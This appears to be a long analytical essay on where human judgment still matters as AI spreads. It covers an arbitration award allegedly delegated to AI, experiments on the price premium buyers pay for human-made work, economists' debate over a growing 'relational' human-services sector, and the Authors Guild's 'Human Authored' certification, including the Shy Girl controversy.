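In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge, and courts will set aside the ruling, called an award, only on narrow grounds. In April 2025 John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of Valve, which runs the video game shop Steam. He claimed that the arbitrator, Michael Saydah, had exceeded his authority and left the judging to AI.

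The public evidence for the AI claim was circumstantial. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), LaPaglia said Saydah had told the parties that he used AI to write articles and that he wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* notes that the 29-page award came 15 days after the final written arguments, over the Christmas holidays. An experienced arbitrator could write 29 pages in that time, so the speed is much weaker evidence than Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds per denial.

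The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 without deciding whether Saydah had used AI improperly, and the allegations remain unproven. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* explains that the case raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 needed to bring it to federal court on other grounds.

A Canadian court did rule on the question in April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. An arbitrator had rejected a claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars because it missed a contractual deadline. Every legal authority in his award was fictitious. The Quebec Superior Court concluded that he had improperly delegated his decision, annulled the award and ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

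The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, however, said he had reached and drafted the decision himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he failed to check. If that is true, he decided the case himself, and the fake citations misled the court about that. An arbitrator who let AI decide the case but carefully checked the citations would have left the court far less evidence of delegation.

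The American Arbitration Association and its international division now openly offer an AI arbitrator. Mayer Brown lists the safeguards as the parties' consent, a defined scope and mandatory human review. Because the parties agree to use an AI arbitrator, its work isn't passed off as human. The human reviewer could still approve the AI's decision without scrutinizing it, especially if that decision is the first the reviewer sees. JAMS, a rival service, uses AI for transcription and has issued guidelines for disputes about AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government.

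### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. Her examples, as recounted on the columnist John Naughton's blog Memex, include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France flight and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

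Most lawyers in Charlotin's database don't fit Elish's description, because they could have looked up the citations and chose not to. Neals's intern comes closer. The intern broke the rules by using ChatGPT, but an unfinished draft became a court opinion because other people's checks failed. A lawyer whose employer expected 50 signed briefs a day would fit the description well.

An employer might find it profitable to pay someone to take the blame. Suppose a firm produces 10,000 AI-drafted documents a year, and checking them properly costs $100 each, or $1 million in total. If one document in 1,000 contains a punishable error and half of those errors come to light, the firm faces five penalties a year. At $50,000 each, these cost $250,000. The firm could hire someone to sign everything unread, pay every fine and still save money. Clients and courts would have a named person to hold responsible,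 but nobody would have judged the work. Suspending the signer's licence would hurt the firm more than a fine, because the firm can't serve the suspension for the signer, although it could look for a replacement.

Defenders of personal liability reply that people check their work when they have something to lose. The two judges' letters offer some support for this. After withdrawing his order, Wingate had a second law clerk review every draft and required staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases. Neals put in writing his ban on using AI for research and drafting, and strengthened his review process. But these are the judges' own accounts, and the changes came only after the parties had pointed out the errors, so the letters don't show that the prospect of blame had made anyone careful beforehand.

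Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment gives better evidence that incentives help people catch errors, although it combined rewards with immediate feedback. A lawyer who signs an unread brief usually gets no feedback unless someone else catches an error in it, and each time nothing happens, the next brief becomes easier to sign unread.

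## What buyers pay for work made by people

Courts and regulators can require a firm to use human judgment even if its customers don't care about it. Customers who do care can have the same effect by paying more for human-made work, provided that this premium covers the extra cost of having a person do it. Researchers measure the premium by asking people to rate a work, asking what they would pay for it, or having them spend real money or time on it. Telling people that AI made a work usually lowers their ratings and the prices they say they would pay, but it made little or no difference in most of the real-money experiments described below.

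### Ratings

*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with 2,965 people in total. In one, 119 people rated 28 images on seven-point scales. The researchers randomly labelled half of the images as human-made and half as AI-made. Participants rated the images labelled AI-made 0.18 points lower on average, and 0.45 points lower for how expensive they looked. More than 70% said they couldn't have told the two kinds apart without the labels.

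Raj, Berg and Seamans found a similar penalty for creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. Across 16 experiments, 27,491 participants rated writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped a person write it. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where one of the researchers works.

People seem to penalize AI work more when they compare it directly with human work. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025), 102 people who had to choose between works tended to prefer human art, but ratings by 250 others didn't reliably show this preference. Horton and his co-authors also found that the AI label had less effect on ratings of qualities such as complexity when each person saw only one kind of label. People judged the same "human-made" painting more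 creative if they had just seen an "AI-made" one.

### Stated prices

In the last of Horton and colleagues' experiments, with 527 participants, labeling a painting as AI-made cut the value people put on it by 62%, though they didn't have to buy it.

*Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72.9% of 70 respondents, most of them students, said they would pay more for human work. But the question compared a human work that showed effort with an AI work that showed none, so we can't tell whether respondents would pay more for the human maker, the visible effort, or both. The question also didn't cover how much more they would pay.

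Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, writing in ProMarket, describe a 2024 experiment that varied whether a person or AI had made a song and whether listeners knew. Listeners liked the AI-generated songs more. Learning that AI had made a song reduced their wish to hear it again and their willingness to pay, mainly among pop listeners. In another of their experiments, which used only electronic dance music, disclosure didn't lower ratings, so the premium may depend on the genre. They don't specify whether listeners had to pay what they offered.

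### Real money and time

To get honest prices, experimenters often ask each participant for a maximum price and then draw a price at random. Anyone whose maximum is at least as high as the drawn price buys at that price, and everyone else buys nothing. Participants who overstate their maximum risk paying more than the item is worth to them, and those who understate it risk missing a good deal.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 Americans read the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They let half of the readers believe that Brown had written it and told the others that ChatGPT had. Halfway through the story, they stopped the readers and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing work they would do, to finish it.

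The AI label lowered an overall quality rating by 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), but it hardly affected how much money or time readers would give up. Those who believed Brown was the author offered 18 cents on average, and the others offered 0.2 cents less. Both groups offered about 2.3 minutes of work, and their reading times differed by about 2%.

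Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, created a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Some participants, including 180 creative professionals, designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI wrote the instructions. Buyers tried each game and bid up to $1 to play it instead of a basic version. Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games bid 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the people's. Those who knew bid 6.0 cents more for the AI's, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups. Buyers in the third study correctly recalled the designer label for 92.8% of the games, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

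This experiment tests an increasingly common case, in which a person supplies the ideas and a machine carries them out. The human designers' ideas shaped the games, but buyers paid no detectable premium for that contribution. Because these designers also used AI, the experiment doesn't measure demand for work made without it.

Auctions of physical art have given mixed results. Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024), in *Valuing AI Art*, planned a laboratory auction of works whose source people couldn't identify by looking. Consumers were indifferent to the source, according to the title of their 2025 paper, *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*. They then designed a larger test with Timo Heinrich, described in *Valuing AI Art* (2026). In it, 1,068 people would bid on prints or on mugs decorated with haiku. Each person would have £12, and the highest bidder in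 a group of four would pay the second-highest bid, so bidding honestly would again be the best strategy. Despite the earlier result, the researchers predicted lower bids for AI work. TUHH's *A Silver Lining?* (2026) announced the resulting paper in July without summarising its findings.

*What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for human work, based on Imas's research with Graelin Mandel. People bid on art prints that the researchers described as having more or less AI involvement, and as either the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-made one. For illustration, if both prints were worth $10 when many copies existed, the only copy would be worth $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if AI did, a 19% premium for the human-made print. Imas doesn't give the actual starting prices or the number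 of bidders.

Stanford GSB describes research by Goldberg and Lam on an online image marketplace whose sales rose after it admitted AI-generated images, while human creators fared worse. Customers may have wanted lower prices or more choice, so the sales don't measure how much extra they would pay for human-made images. Any such premium was too small to protect the human creators.

### Why ratings and payments differ

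The gap between ratings and payments may be smaller than it looks. In Abel and Johnson's data, readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would reduce offers by 1.3 cents, too little to detect reliably with 654 readers. Within the margin of error, the reduction could be as large as about 2.8 cents, or 15%. A rough calculation from Conlon and Schwardmann's statistics similarly allows for a human-made premium of 6 or 7 cents on games that buyers in the first study bid about 40 cents for. For these products, the two experiments rule out a drop anywhere near 62%, but they don't rule out a modest premium for human work.

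Some of the gap between what people say they prefer and what they pay for is probably real, because people can state a preference without spending money. In Abel and Johnson's study, 36.6% of readers said they would pay more for human writing. Among these readers, the AI label lowered ratings by half a standard deviation but made no significant difference to what they offered to pay. People may also notice quality without wanting to pay for it. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026), 117 people bid for access to AI-written text, and their bids were not significantly related to how highly they rated its style.

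Real markets could produce a larger premium than these experiments did. Abel and Johnson point out that their readers decided in private, but people may buy human work partly to show others what they value. Readers were also halfway through the story when they made their offers. Someone who wants to know how a story ends may care less about the author than someone choosing a book would.

Even so, a modest premium pays for little human work. On 2,000 copies of a $10 e-book, a 10% premium brings in an extra $2,000. That could pay an editor for a few days, but it wouldn't support most authors for the months it takes to write a book.

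### Possible causes of the premium

The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, the AI label reduced estimates of production time by 77%, more than it reduced estimates of value. Lower perceived effort could explain part of the drop in value, but the label also changed beliefs about the maker. A test of effort alone would vary perceived effort while keeping the maker the same.

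Conlon and Schwardmann's first study gives some evidence that knowing the effort behind a design doesn't make buyers pay more for it, at least for cheap games. Its buyers had just designed games themselves and knew how much work was involved, but they still didn't pay more for human designs.

Sultana and colleagues conclude that signs of effort also improve people's opinions of AI work. The claim is plausible but untested, since they give no figure to support it and their questionnaire had no question comparing AI work with and without such signs. If it is right, sellers could raise the price of AI work by adding a convincing video of someone making it.

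Connection with the maker could include admiration for a particular artist and concern for artists' incomes. Among Abel and Johnson's readers who said they would pay more for human writing, 63.9% cited writers' livelihoods. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this motive by telling some buyers that their payment would go to the game's designer and others that it wouldn't. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much more they would pay for AI games. But the designers were anonymous, and a fan might well pay to support a musician they have followed for years. Abel and Johnson named an author and gave a short biography, which didn't raise payments. However, a short biography is a weak substitute for years of reading someone's books.

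Imas and Mandel provide the most direct evidence on uniqueness, because they varied the number of copies separately from AI's involvement. Imas thinks that people regard AI work as something anyone could produce again, however few copies exist. This would give painters and potters more protection than novelists or programmers, whose work normally sells in identical copies. (Imas also uses the result in a broader forecast about the economy, which the next section examines.)

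Moral objection to AI seems to explain less. Only about 12% of all readers in Abel and Johnson's study said they would pay more for human writing and gave ethical or environmental concerns as a reason. Horton and colleagues found that the AI label lowered evaluations whatever people thought of AI in general. According to MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* that people rated content more favourably when they knew a person had made it, but not less favourably when they knew AI had. A moral objection should have lowered the ratings of AI content.

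Raj and colleagues trace the penalty for AI work to lower perceived authenticity. This fits their data, but people who call work "authentic" may partly be restating their preference for human work. The word could also cover effort, connection and uniqueness, so the finding doesn't show which of them matters.

### Whether buyers want human work or only the belief in it

Most of these experiments change only the label on a work, so they measure how much people value the belief that a person made it. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, GPT-4 wrote the whole story, but readers rated it higher when they thought Brown had written it. A false claim of human work can therefore earn as much praise as a true one.

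People also form such beliefs without a label. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a person or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The median participant got 60% right. People judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The tendency was about as strong for AI-generated favourites. Even among people with the most negative opinions of AI art, at least a third had as their favourite an AI-generated picture they believed a person had made.

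People might like a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they might believe a person made it because they like it. In the second case, a seller of excellent AI work may not need to lie about who made it, because buyers will assume a person did.

Someone who paid extra for a "hand-painted" portrait and later learned that a machine had made it would probably feel cheated and want a refund, even though the picture hadn't changed. That suggests they wanted a person to have painted it, and that believing so mattered to them because they thought it was true. Businesses seem to expect this reaction. Friedrichsen and colleagues mention that the publisher Hachette withdrew a horror novel after concerns that AI had helped write it.

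The experiments don't show whether buyers value human authorship itself or only the belief in it, because learning the truth also destroys the belief. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated an image without knowing its source, then liked it less after learning that AI had made it. Buyers who wanted only a pleasant belief would react the same way as buyers who wanted the fact. In a better test, people would choose in advance between a human work and an equally attractive AI work that they would forever believe was human. If they would pay more for the human work, they must value something beyond their own future belief.

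Until someone discovers the deception, a seller earns the same from both kinds of buyer. But buyers who want the work to have actually been made by a person have a reason to pay for investigations and support penalties for fraud, even when they don't doubt their own purchases. In the model from the first section, this makes exposure more likely and the penalties larger, which encourages honest work more effectively than a higher price does.

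Buyers also have trouble valuing work that combines human and AI contributions. Horton and colleagues showed people a painting described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI. People who had just seen an "AI-made" painting credited the artist with 54% of the work, while those who had just seen a "human-made" one credited the artist with 37%. Raj and colleagues found that ratings fell even when AI had only assisted the writer. A novelist who makes every creative decision but uses AI to check the manuscript therefore has a reason to hide that use. If she admits it, she may get lower ratings than a rival who secretly had AI write the whole book.

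## Whether demand for human involvement can stay a large part of the economy

Buyers paid little or nothing extra for human work in most of the real-money experiments, but they had today's incomes and chose among today's products. Imas argues in his 2026 essay that demand for human involvement will grow as automation makes people richer. His relational sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. His opening example is Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas after deciding it had automated its cafés too much.

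### How automation could move workers into human services

Imas argues that as AI makes products cheaper, workers move out of the automated industries and into the relational sector. Lower prices raise a household's real income because the same pay buys more. Richer households spend a larger share of their budget on things like restaurant meals and personal attention, and businesses have to hire people to provide them. Something similar happened to farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today, even though Americans still have plenty to eat.

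Relative costs can strengthen the effect. If machines make chairs at a tenth of the cost while an hour of childcare still takes an hour of someone's work, childcare becomes expensive compared with chairs and takes up more of the family budget. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Imas welcomes it in this case because the money parents spend on childcare pays someone's wages.

Whether the sector's share grows depends mainly on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $5,000, or 10%, on human services. Its income then grows tenfold while prices stay the same. With an elasticity of 1.2, it will spend about $79,000 on them, or 16% of its income. With an elasticity of 0.9, it will spend about $40,000, or 8%. The household buys far more human help in both cases, but the share rises only if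 the elasticity is above 1.

Imas expects a high elasticity because people want what others want and can't have, a tendency that the philosopher René Girard called mimetic desire. In an experiment by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to get it. A desire to have more than others is hard to satisfy, no matter how rich everyone becomes.

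This explanation works better for handmade suits than for nursing, since exclusivity is rarely why patients want a nurse. Imas also believes people value empathy and connection for their own sake. That fits nursing well, but it gives less reason to expect demand to keep growing, because a patient can have enough company.

### What the spending data support

Imas's main historical evidence concerns structural change, the movement of spending and workers between sectors as a country develops. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) used household surveys from the United States and India and postwar data on 39 countries to estimate the causes. Rising incomes accounted for over 73% of the employment shifts its model predicted (Imas gives the figure as over 75%). An earlier model by Timo Boppart gave income and prices roughly equal weight,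 so the estimated income effect depends on the model.

For the average American household, Comin and colleagues found an income elasticity of 1.20 for services, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 0.37 for food eaten at home. But their services category includes housing, utilities and television subscriptions, which involve little human contact. The elasticity also seems to be lower in richer countries. For 2000, they estimated it at 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands. At an elasticity of 1.04, a tenfold rise in income would raise a category's share of spending from 10% to only about 11%.

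Imas also cites American household spending in 2022. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. These categories are again only a rough guide to demand for human involvement. A family may pay for a private school to get its child into a good university, and would accept a machine that did this better.

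His other source is research by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive goods and services. Labour intensity comes closer to measuring human work, but it includes workers the buyer never meets. A luxury car may require many hours of labour because no machine can yet do the work, and the buyer might not care if a machine did it instead.

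Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards the relational sector. He also expects labour to remain a substantial part of the economy, even if the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls below its present level of roughly 60%. He thinks the argument fits rich countries best, because many poorer ones depend on selling commodities that machines may soon make elsewhere. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that the hopeful outcome depends on automation moving slowly enough for workers to adapt.

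The labour share can fall even as the human sector grows. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which public services are more labour-intensive than private industry, and the overall labour share is the average of the two, weighted by their size. Suppose wages make up 70% of costs in services and 50% elsewhere. If services grow from 20% to 40% of the economy, the labour share rises from 54% to 58%. If automation also cuts the wage share by ten percentage points in both sectors, the labour share falls to 48% despite the growth in services.

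### Trammell's singers

Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, thinks the labour share will probably approach zero in the long run. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), his essay on the subject, begins with a model in which the opposite happens. A person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so people care much more about the machine-made goods. But *K* can grow without limit and *L* can't, because there are only so many people. Eventually one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing, and people spend nearly all their money on each other.

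Trammell doubts this outcome because, in the model, machines can make only a fixed range of goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people are much richer, but singers still receive a negligible share of spending because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Most people would prefer a first car or smartphone to a second herd of horses. AI could speed up the creation of new products by designing them as well as making them.

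A variant of Trammell's formula shows how much depends on the speed of invention. It replaces the first term with 10*N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)), where *N* measures the range of things that machines can make. The table gives the share of spending that goes to human services when each person has one unit of them.

| Machine output per person | No new goods | Range grows with the square root of output | Range grows as fast as output |
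|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 89% | 0.1% |

In the middle case, inventors keep creating new goods, but people eventually spend most of their money on human services. The share spent on those services barely changes during the first tenfold rise in output, so a long period in which singers earn a tiny share doesn't rule out a later increase, though that increase could take a thousand years.

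Trammell also points out that human services take time to enjoy. As machine entertainment improves, an evening with a human performer means giving up something better, and people might turn down a mediocre concert even if it were free. He likewise expects that a rich passenger who prefers driverless taxis wouldn't take a human-driven one however low the fare, because the time spent on the trip matters more to them than the money.

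Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. Trammell's figures put the arts, entertainment and recreation at about 1.1% of the American economy, but Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs in education, care, hospitality and similar fields. He accepts that factories displaced most artisans, but says this happened because people who could barely afford a shirt bought the cheap one. He argues that richer people may go back to caring who made it.

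This reply broadens the category but doesn't settle its future size. Machines can't yet do much of the work in those 50 million people's fields, so the number doesn't show how many of these workers customers would pay to keep if machines could do their jobs. Imas also cites the spending of today's billionaires. Trammell objects that it may be a poor guide to future spending, just as a medieval lord's spending would have been a poor guide to that of a modern American, who has far more to choose from.

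### Patel's machine economy

In his podcast interview with two economists, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Dwarkesh Patel raised an objection that doesn't depend on consumers' tastes. Only people care whether a barista is human. They pay each other for services, but they also buy machine-made goods, and that money need not return to workers, because automated factories can buy their parts, research and transport from other automated firms. The machine economy could therefore grow on its own, while the human economy depends on what people spend on each other.

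Suppose human services make up 30% of an economy and grow by 3% a year, while everything else grows by 10%. After 30 years, human services would be about 2.4 times their original size but less than 6% of the economy. Workers might be better off in absolute terms, and Trammell himself thinks wages may well rise. But the owners of machines would have nearly all the income, and with it much of the power to decide what the economy produces.

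Patel adds that the people with the most money already invest most of it. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares. Trammell agrees that people who always want more capital will save the most and so could eventually hold most of the wealth. Once robots can build data centres and factories, such investment needn't employ anyone.

Imas answers that returns on capital would fall if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, which would encourage the rich to spend more on each other. He also notes that past industrialists tended to give away or spend their fortunes, partly to win admiration. But he concedes that he has no answer if wealth becomes so concentrated that a few determined accumulators dominate, and he sees no reason why autonomous AI systems would prefer dealing with people. Patel's objection is therefore harder for him to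 answer than the one about singers, because a strong human preference for human company wouldn't solve it.

### Rival models and missing data

Other recent economic models disagree largely because they make different assumptions about whether a machine can replace the person. Fortune (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which some human work remains but no longer shares in economic growth. In the model, a worker's pay can't exceed the cost of doing the same work with computing power, and labour's share of the economy falls to zero. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines how labour income can collapse as the tasks that need people disappear. Neither result applies directly when customers regard a machine's version as a different product, because then no amount of computing power can replace the worker.

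In *The Skill Content of AI*, Wong (2026) assumes a limit on what AI can learn. He argues that AI's training data contain no first-person experience, so some tasks will always need a human contribution, and pay for it will rise as AI becomes cheaper. If he is right, people would keep work because they can do something machines can't, regardless of how customers feel about machines. But AI systems learn from huge numbers of people describing their experiences, so it is unclear which tasks they would be unable to learn.

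Data on the labour share are not yet enough to choose between these views. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, found no decline in the American labour share in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, once he corrected for customs duties. That is consistent with Imas's argument, but also with the simpler possibility that automation hasn't gone far enough to measurably affect the labour share.

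Imas says that economists don't know the relevant demand elasticities and that the main American database of job tasks is out of date. To identify relational jobs, he proposes asking people what they would pay for a service provided entirely by machines, and for the same service with one task left to a person. Patel points out that surveys can't measure future demand for products that don't exist yet, because nobody can say how much they will want them.

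These elasticities matter for jobs as well as spending. Imas describes the work of doctors and teachers as about half relational today. If AI took over the other half, five doctors could spend as much time with patients as ten do now. All ten would keep their jobs only if patients wanted twice as much of their time, perhaps in longer or more frequent appointments.

### Presence and judgment

Even if Imas is right that these jobs will survive, they might involve little human judgment. He describes a doctor's job in which machines do everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. He counts the job as relational if people will pay more to keep the doctor for that part. The doctor may be very good with patients, but the machine has made the medical decision.

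A doctor who delivers an AI's diagnosis need not be deceiving the patient. If the patient knows that AI made the diagnosis, the doctor is openly selling comfort and explanation. The clinic makes a false claim of human work only if it presents the diagnosis as the doctor's own. The doctor's thinking still affects the conversation, for example when deciding how much to tell a frightened patient at once. It might even affect the diagnosis, if the patient mentions a symptom that the system missed and the doctor has the skill and authority to reopen the case. But a doctor who hasn't diagnosed anyone for ten years may lack both the skill and the authority to do that.

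Demand for human involvement can be for a person's presence, meaning their company, attention or care, or for their judgment, meaning what they think. Most human services combine the two. The table separates them for five familiar cases, based on analysis rather than survey data.

| Provider | Bought for presence | Bought for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Comfort during bad news | A second opinion on the diagnosis |
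| Teacher | Attention and encouragement | A decision about what a struggling pupil should try next |
| Financial adviser | Reassurance when markets fall | A view on whether to sell |
| Restaurant | A friendly waiter | A chef's own menu |
| Bookseller | A chat at the till | A personal recommendation |

One way to tell demand for human judgment from demand for human company is to ask whether customers would still pay if they knew the provider was repeating an AI's answers. A café customer who enjoys talking to the barista wouldn't mind if software had chosen the coffee beans, but someone who asks a bookseller for a personal favourite would feel misled if the shop's software had picked it.

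People may also pay for a human presence when the work is poor. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* observes that bars across America pay terrible bands to play live, although anyone can listen to a great recording instead. But hardly anyone would choose a less accurate diagnosis because a person made it, so demand for medical, legal or financial judgment will probably move to machines if they become clearly more accurate.

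Taste is different because a customer may want a particular person's opinion rather than the most accurate one. A reader who has followed a critic for years wants to know what that critic thinks of a new film, and can't learn that from a machine's review, however perceptive. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns expects cheap production to create many more small communities with their own standards and experts. She also expects each community to reward a few people at the top, as the best reviewer of fountain pens attracts far more readers than the tenth best. Demand for taste could therefore keep some people's judgment valuable without employing many people.

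Willemyns suggests that for most workers the scarce quality would be presence itself, and that people would become warmer and more attentive because it pays. That might make hospitals and schools pleasant, but it would also give a medical student good reason to practise bedside manner and little reason to learn to spot a rare disease.

Presence has another commercial advantage, because customers can check it. A patient can see whether a doctor is in the room and paying attention, but not whether the doctor thought about the diagnosis or read it off a screen. So a clinic that sells company has to provide a person who is good company, while one that charges extra for its doctors' own opinions must compete with a clinic that charges the same and lets the software decide.

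## Labels that certify books as written by people

Several organisations now certify books as human-written, for readers who care whether a person wrote a novel but can't tell from the text. Some rely on the author's word, and others examine the text.

### How the "Human Authored" mark works

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for American writers, introduced its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. In March 2026 it opened the mark to anyone with a book published in the United States. An author registers each title and signs a licence agreement declaring that one or more people wrote the text. Members pay nothing, and the Guild checks their identity when they join. Non-members pay $10 per title and prove who they are through an outside service. The author receives a logo for the cover and a registration number, which readers can look up in a public database. Authors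 need special permission to register more than ten titles a year.

The Authors Guild relies on its own monitoring and on reports from readers and other authors to find misuse of its mark, and doesn't inspect manuscripts. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, an author who puts the mark on AI-generated text breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* notes that the licence also lets the Guild make such an author notify distributors and customers.

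By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 4.17 million titles registered in the United States in 2025. Even if all the certified books had come out that year, they would have made up only about one in 830 of those titles.

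### What AI use the mark allows

The Guild's definition allows AI to generate or modify only "a de minimis (e.g., very small or trifling) amount of text". Writers can use spelling and grammar checkers and include an AI-made index, but they can't have AI rewrite whole sentences.

The terms of March 2026 also allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining, or any purposes other than generating text". Some authors objected that a detailed AI outline could replace much of a writer's creative work. By early May the Authors Guild had removed brainstorming and outlining from the definition, as it explained in *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. Its *Human Authored Certification* page still listed brainstorming as acceptable in June, but no longer did by August. The current FAQ still accepts brainstorming and outlining with AI, but "only at a very high level".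 It says that using AI to develop characters and plot violates the spirit of the mark, even if no AI text appears in the book.

The definition covers only the text. A novelist who takes the whole plot from a chatbot but writes every sentence seems to meet it, while one who invents the story, the characters and the ending but then lets AI rewrite the sentences does not. The second novelist may well have made more of the decisions that shape the book, so the mark is a rough guide to how much human judgment went into the book.

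### Schemes that check more than a signature

Britain's Society of Authors launched its own logo in March 2026, according to To Vima's *AI και λογοτεχνία* (2026). Authors register their works with the Society and display the logo on their books. The Society is also a partner in the Guild's programme. It handles books published in the United Kingdom, while the Guild certifies those published in the United States, wherever the author lives.

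A commercial service called Verify My Writing uses Pangram's AI detector to scan each book and give it a "human score" out of 100. A score of 95 or more earns a seal. Scanning costs up to $90, and a certificate costs another $10. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, asked the founder why writers would pay for a seal that no agent, publisher or retailer requires. He said writers take pride in having done the work and want to stand out.

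Authortegrity, a project of the book designer Damon Freeman, planned to combine a scan with other evidence, including the author's identity, earlier books, drafts and people willing to vouch for the author. Freeman wanted the process to be easy for a real author but too much trouble for someone mass-producing AI books. However, he counted a book as human-authored if people had created just half of it. The service was on hold by January 2026.

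### The dispute over *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. To Vima reports that the large publisher Hachette bought the North American rights that July. Hachette's British arm released an edition late that year, and its Orbit imprint scheduled an American edition for spring 2026.

Readers began to suspect that AI had written the book. Wall, in *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns*, dates the first doubts to mid-2025, when a Reddit user claiming to be a book editor criticised the book's repetitive style. Other accounts place the main wave of accusations in early 2026. A YouTube reviewer argued at length that AI had written it in a video posted on 19 January, according to The Tab's *‘My name is ruined’* (2026).

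The New York Times then investigated. Pangram's founder, Max Spero, ran the novel through his software, which classified 78% of the text as AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The newspaper's own analysis with several detection tools found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and heavy use of groups of three. On 19 March Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one, which had sold about 1,800 print copies.

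Ballard denies using AI. She told the newspaper that an acquaintance she hired to work on the earlier, self-published version had used AI tools. She declined to give details because she was pursuing legal action, and wrote that "my name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

It is harder to establish what Hachette knew before March. Publishers Weekly (2026) reported that readers had raised alarms for months and that the company removed the book from its website shortly after the Times approached it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the removal came one day after that approach. But Hachette maintained that Orbit had decided to cancel "prior to article" (Somers, 2026, *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*). Both accounts can be true, since Orbit could have decided after hearing from the reporters but before they published. Hachette called its review of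 the text thorough and lengthy but did not say publicly when it began. The accusations had been easy to find online for at least two months.

It is also unclear what the review concluded, so the authorship of *Shy Girl* remains in dispute. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports a finding that AI had generated large portions of the book, but Wall writes that Hachette made no definitive statement on the claims.

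The 78% score is weak evidence of whether AI wrote Ballard's novel from scratch or an editor ran the manuscript through a chatbot, because a detector would flag both. A copy of the manuscript from before the editing would be much better evidence.

A self-declared label would not have prevented the problem. The novelist Andrea Bartz notes in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?* that Ballard could in theory have put the Guild's mark on the cover. If Ballard's account is accurate, she could have signed the declaration in good faith, without knowing what had happened to her text.

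### How doubt can drive out human work

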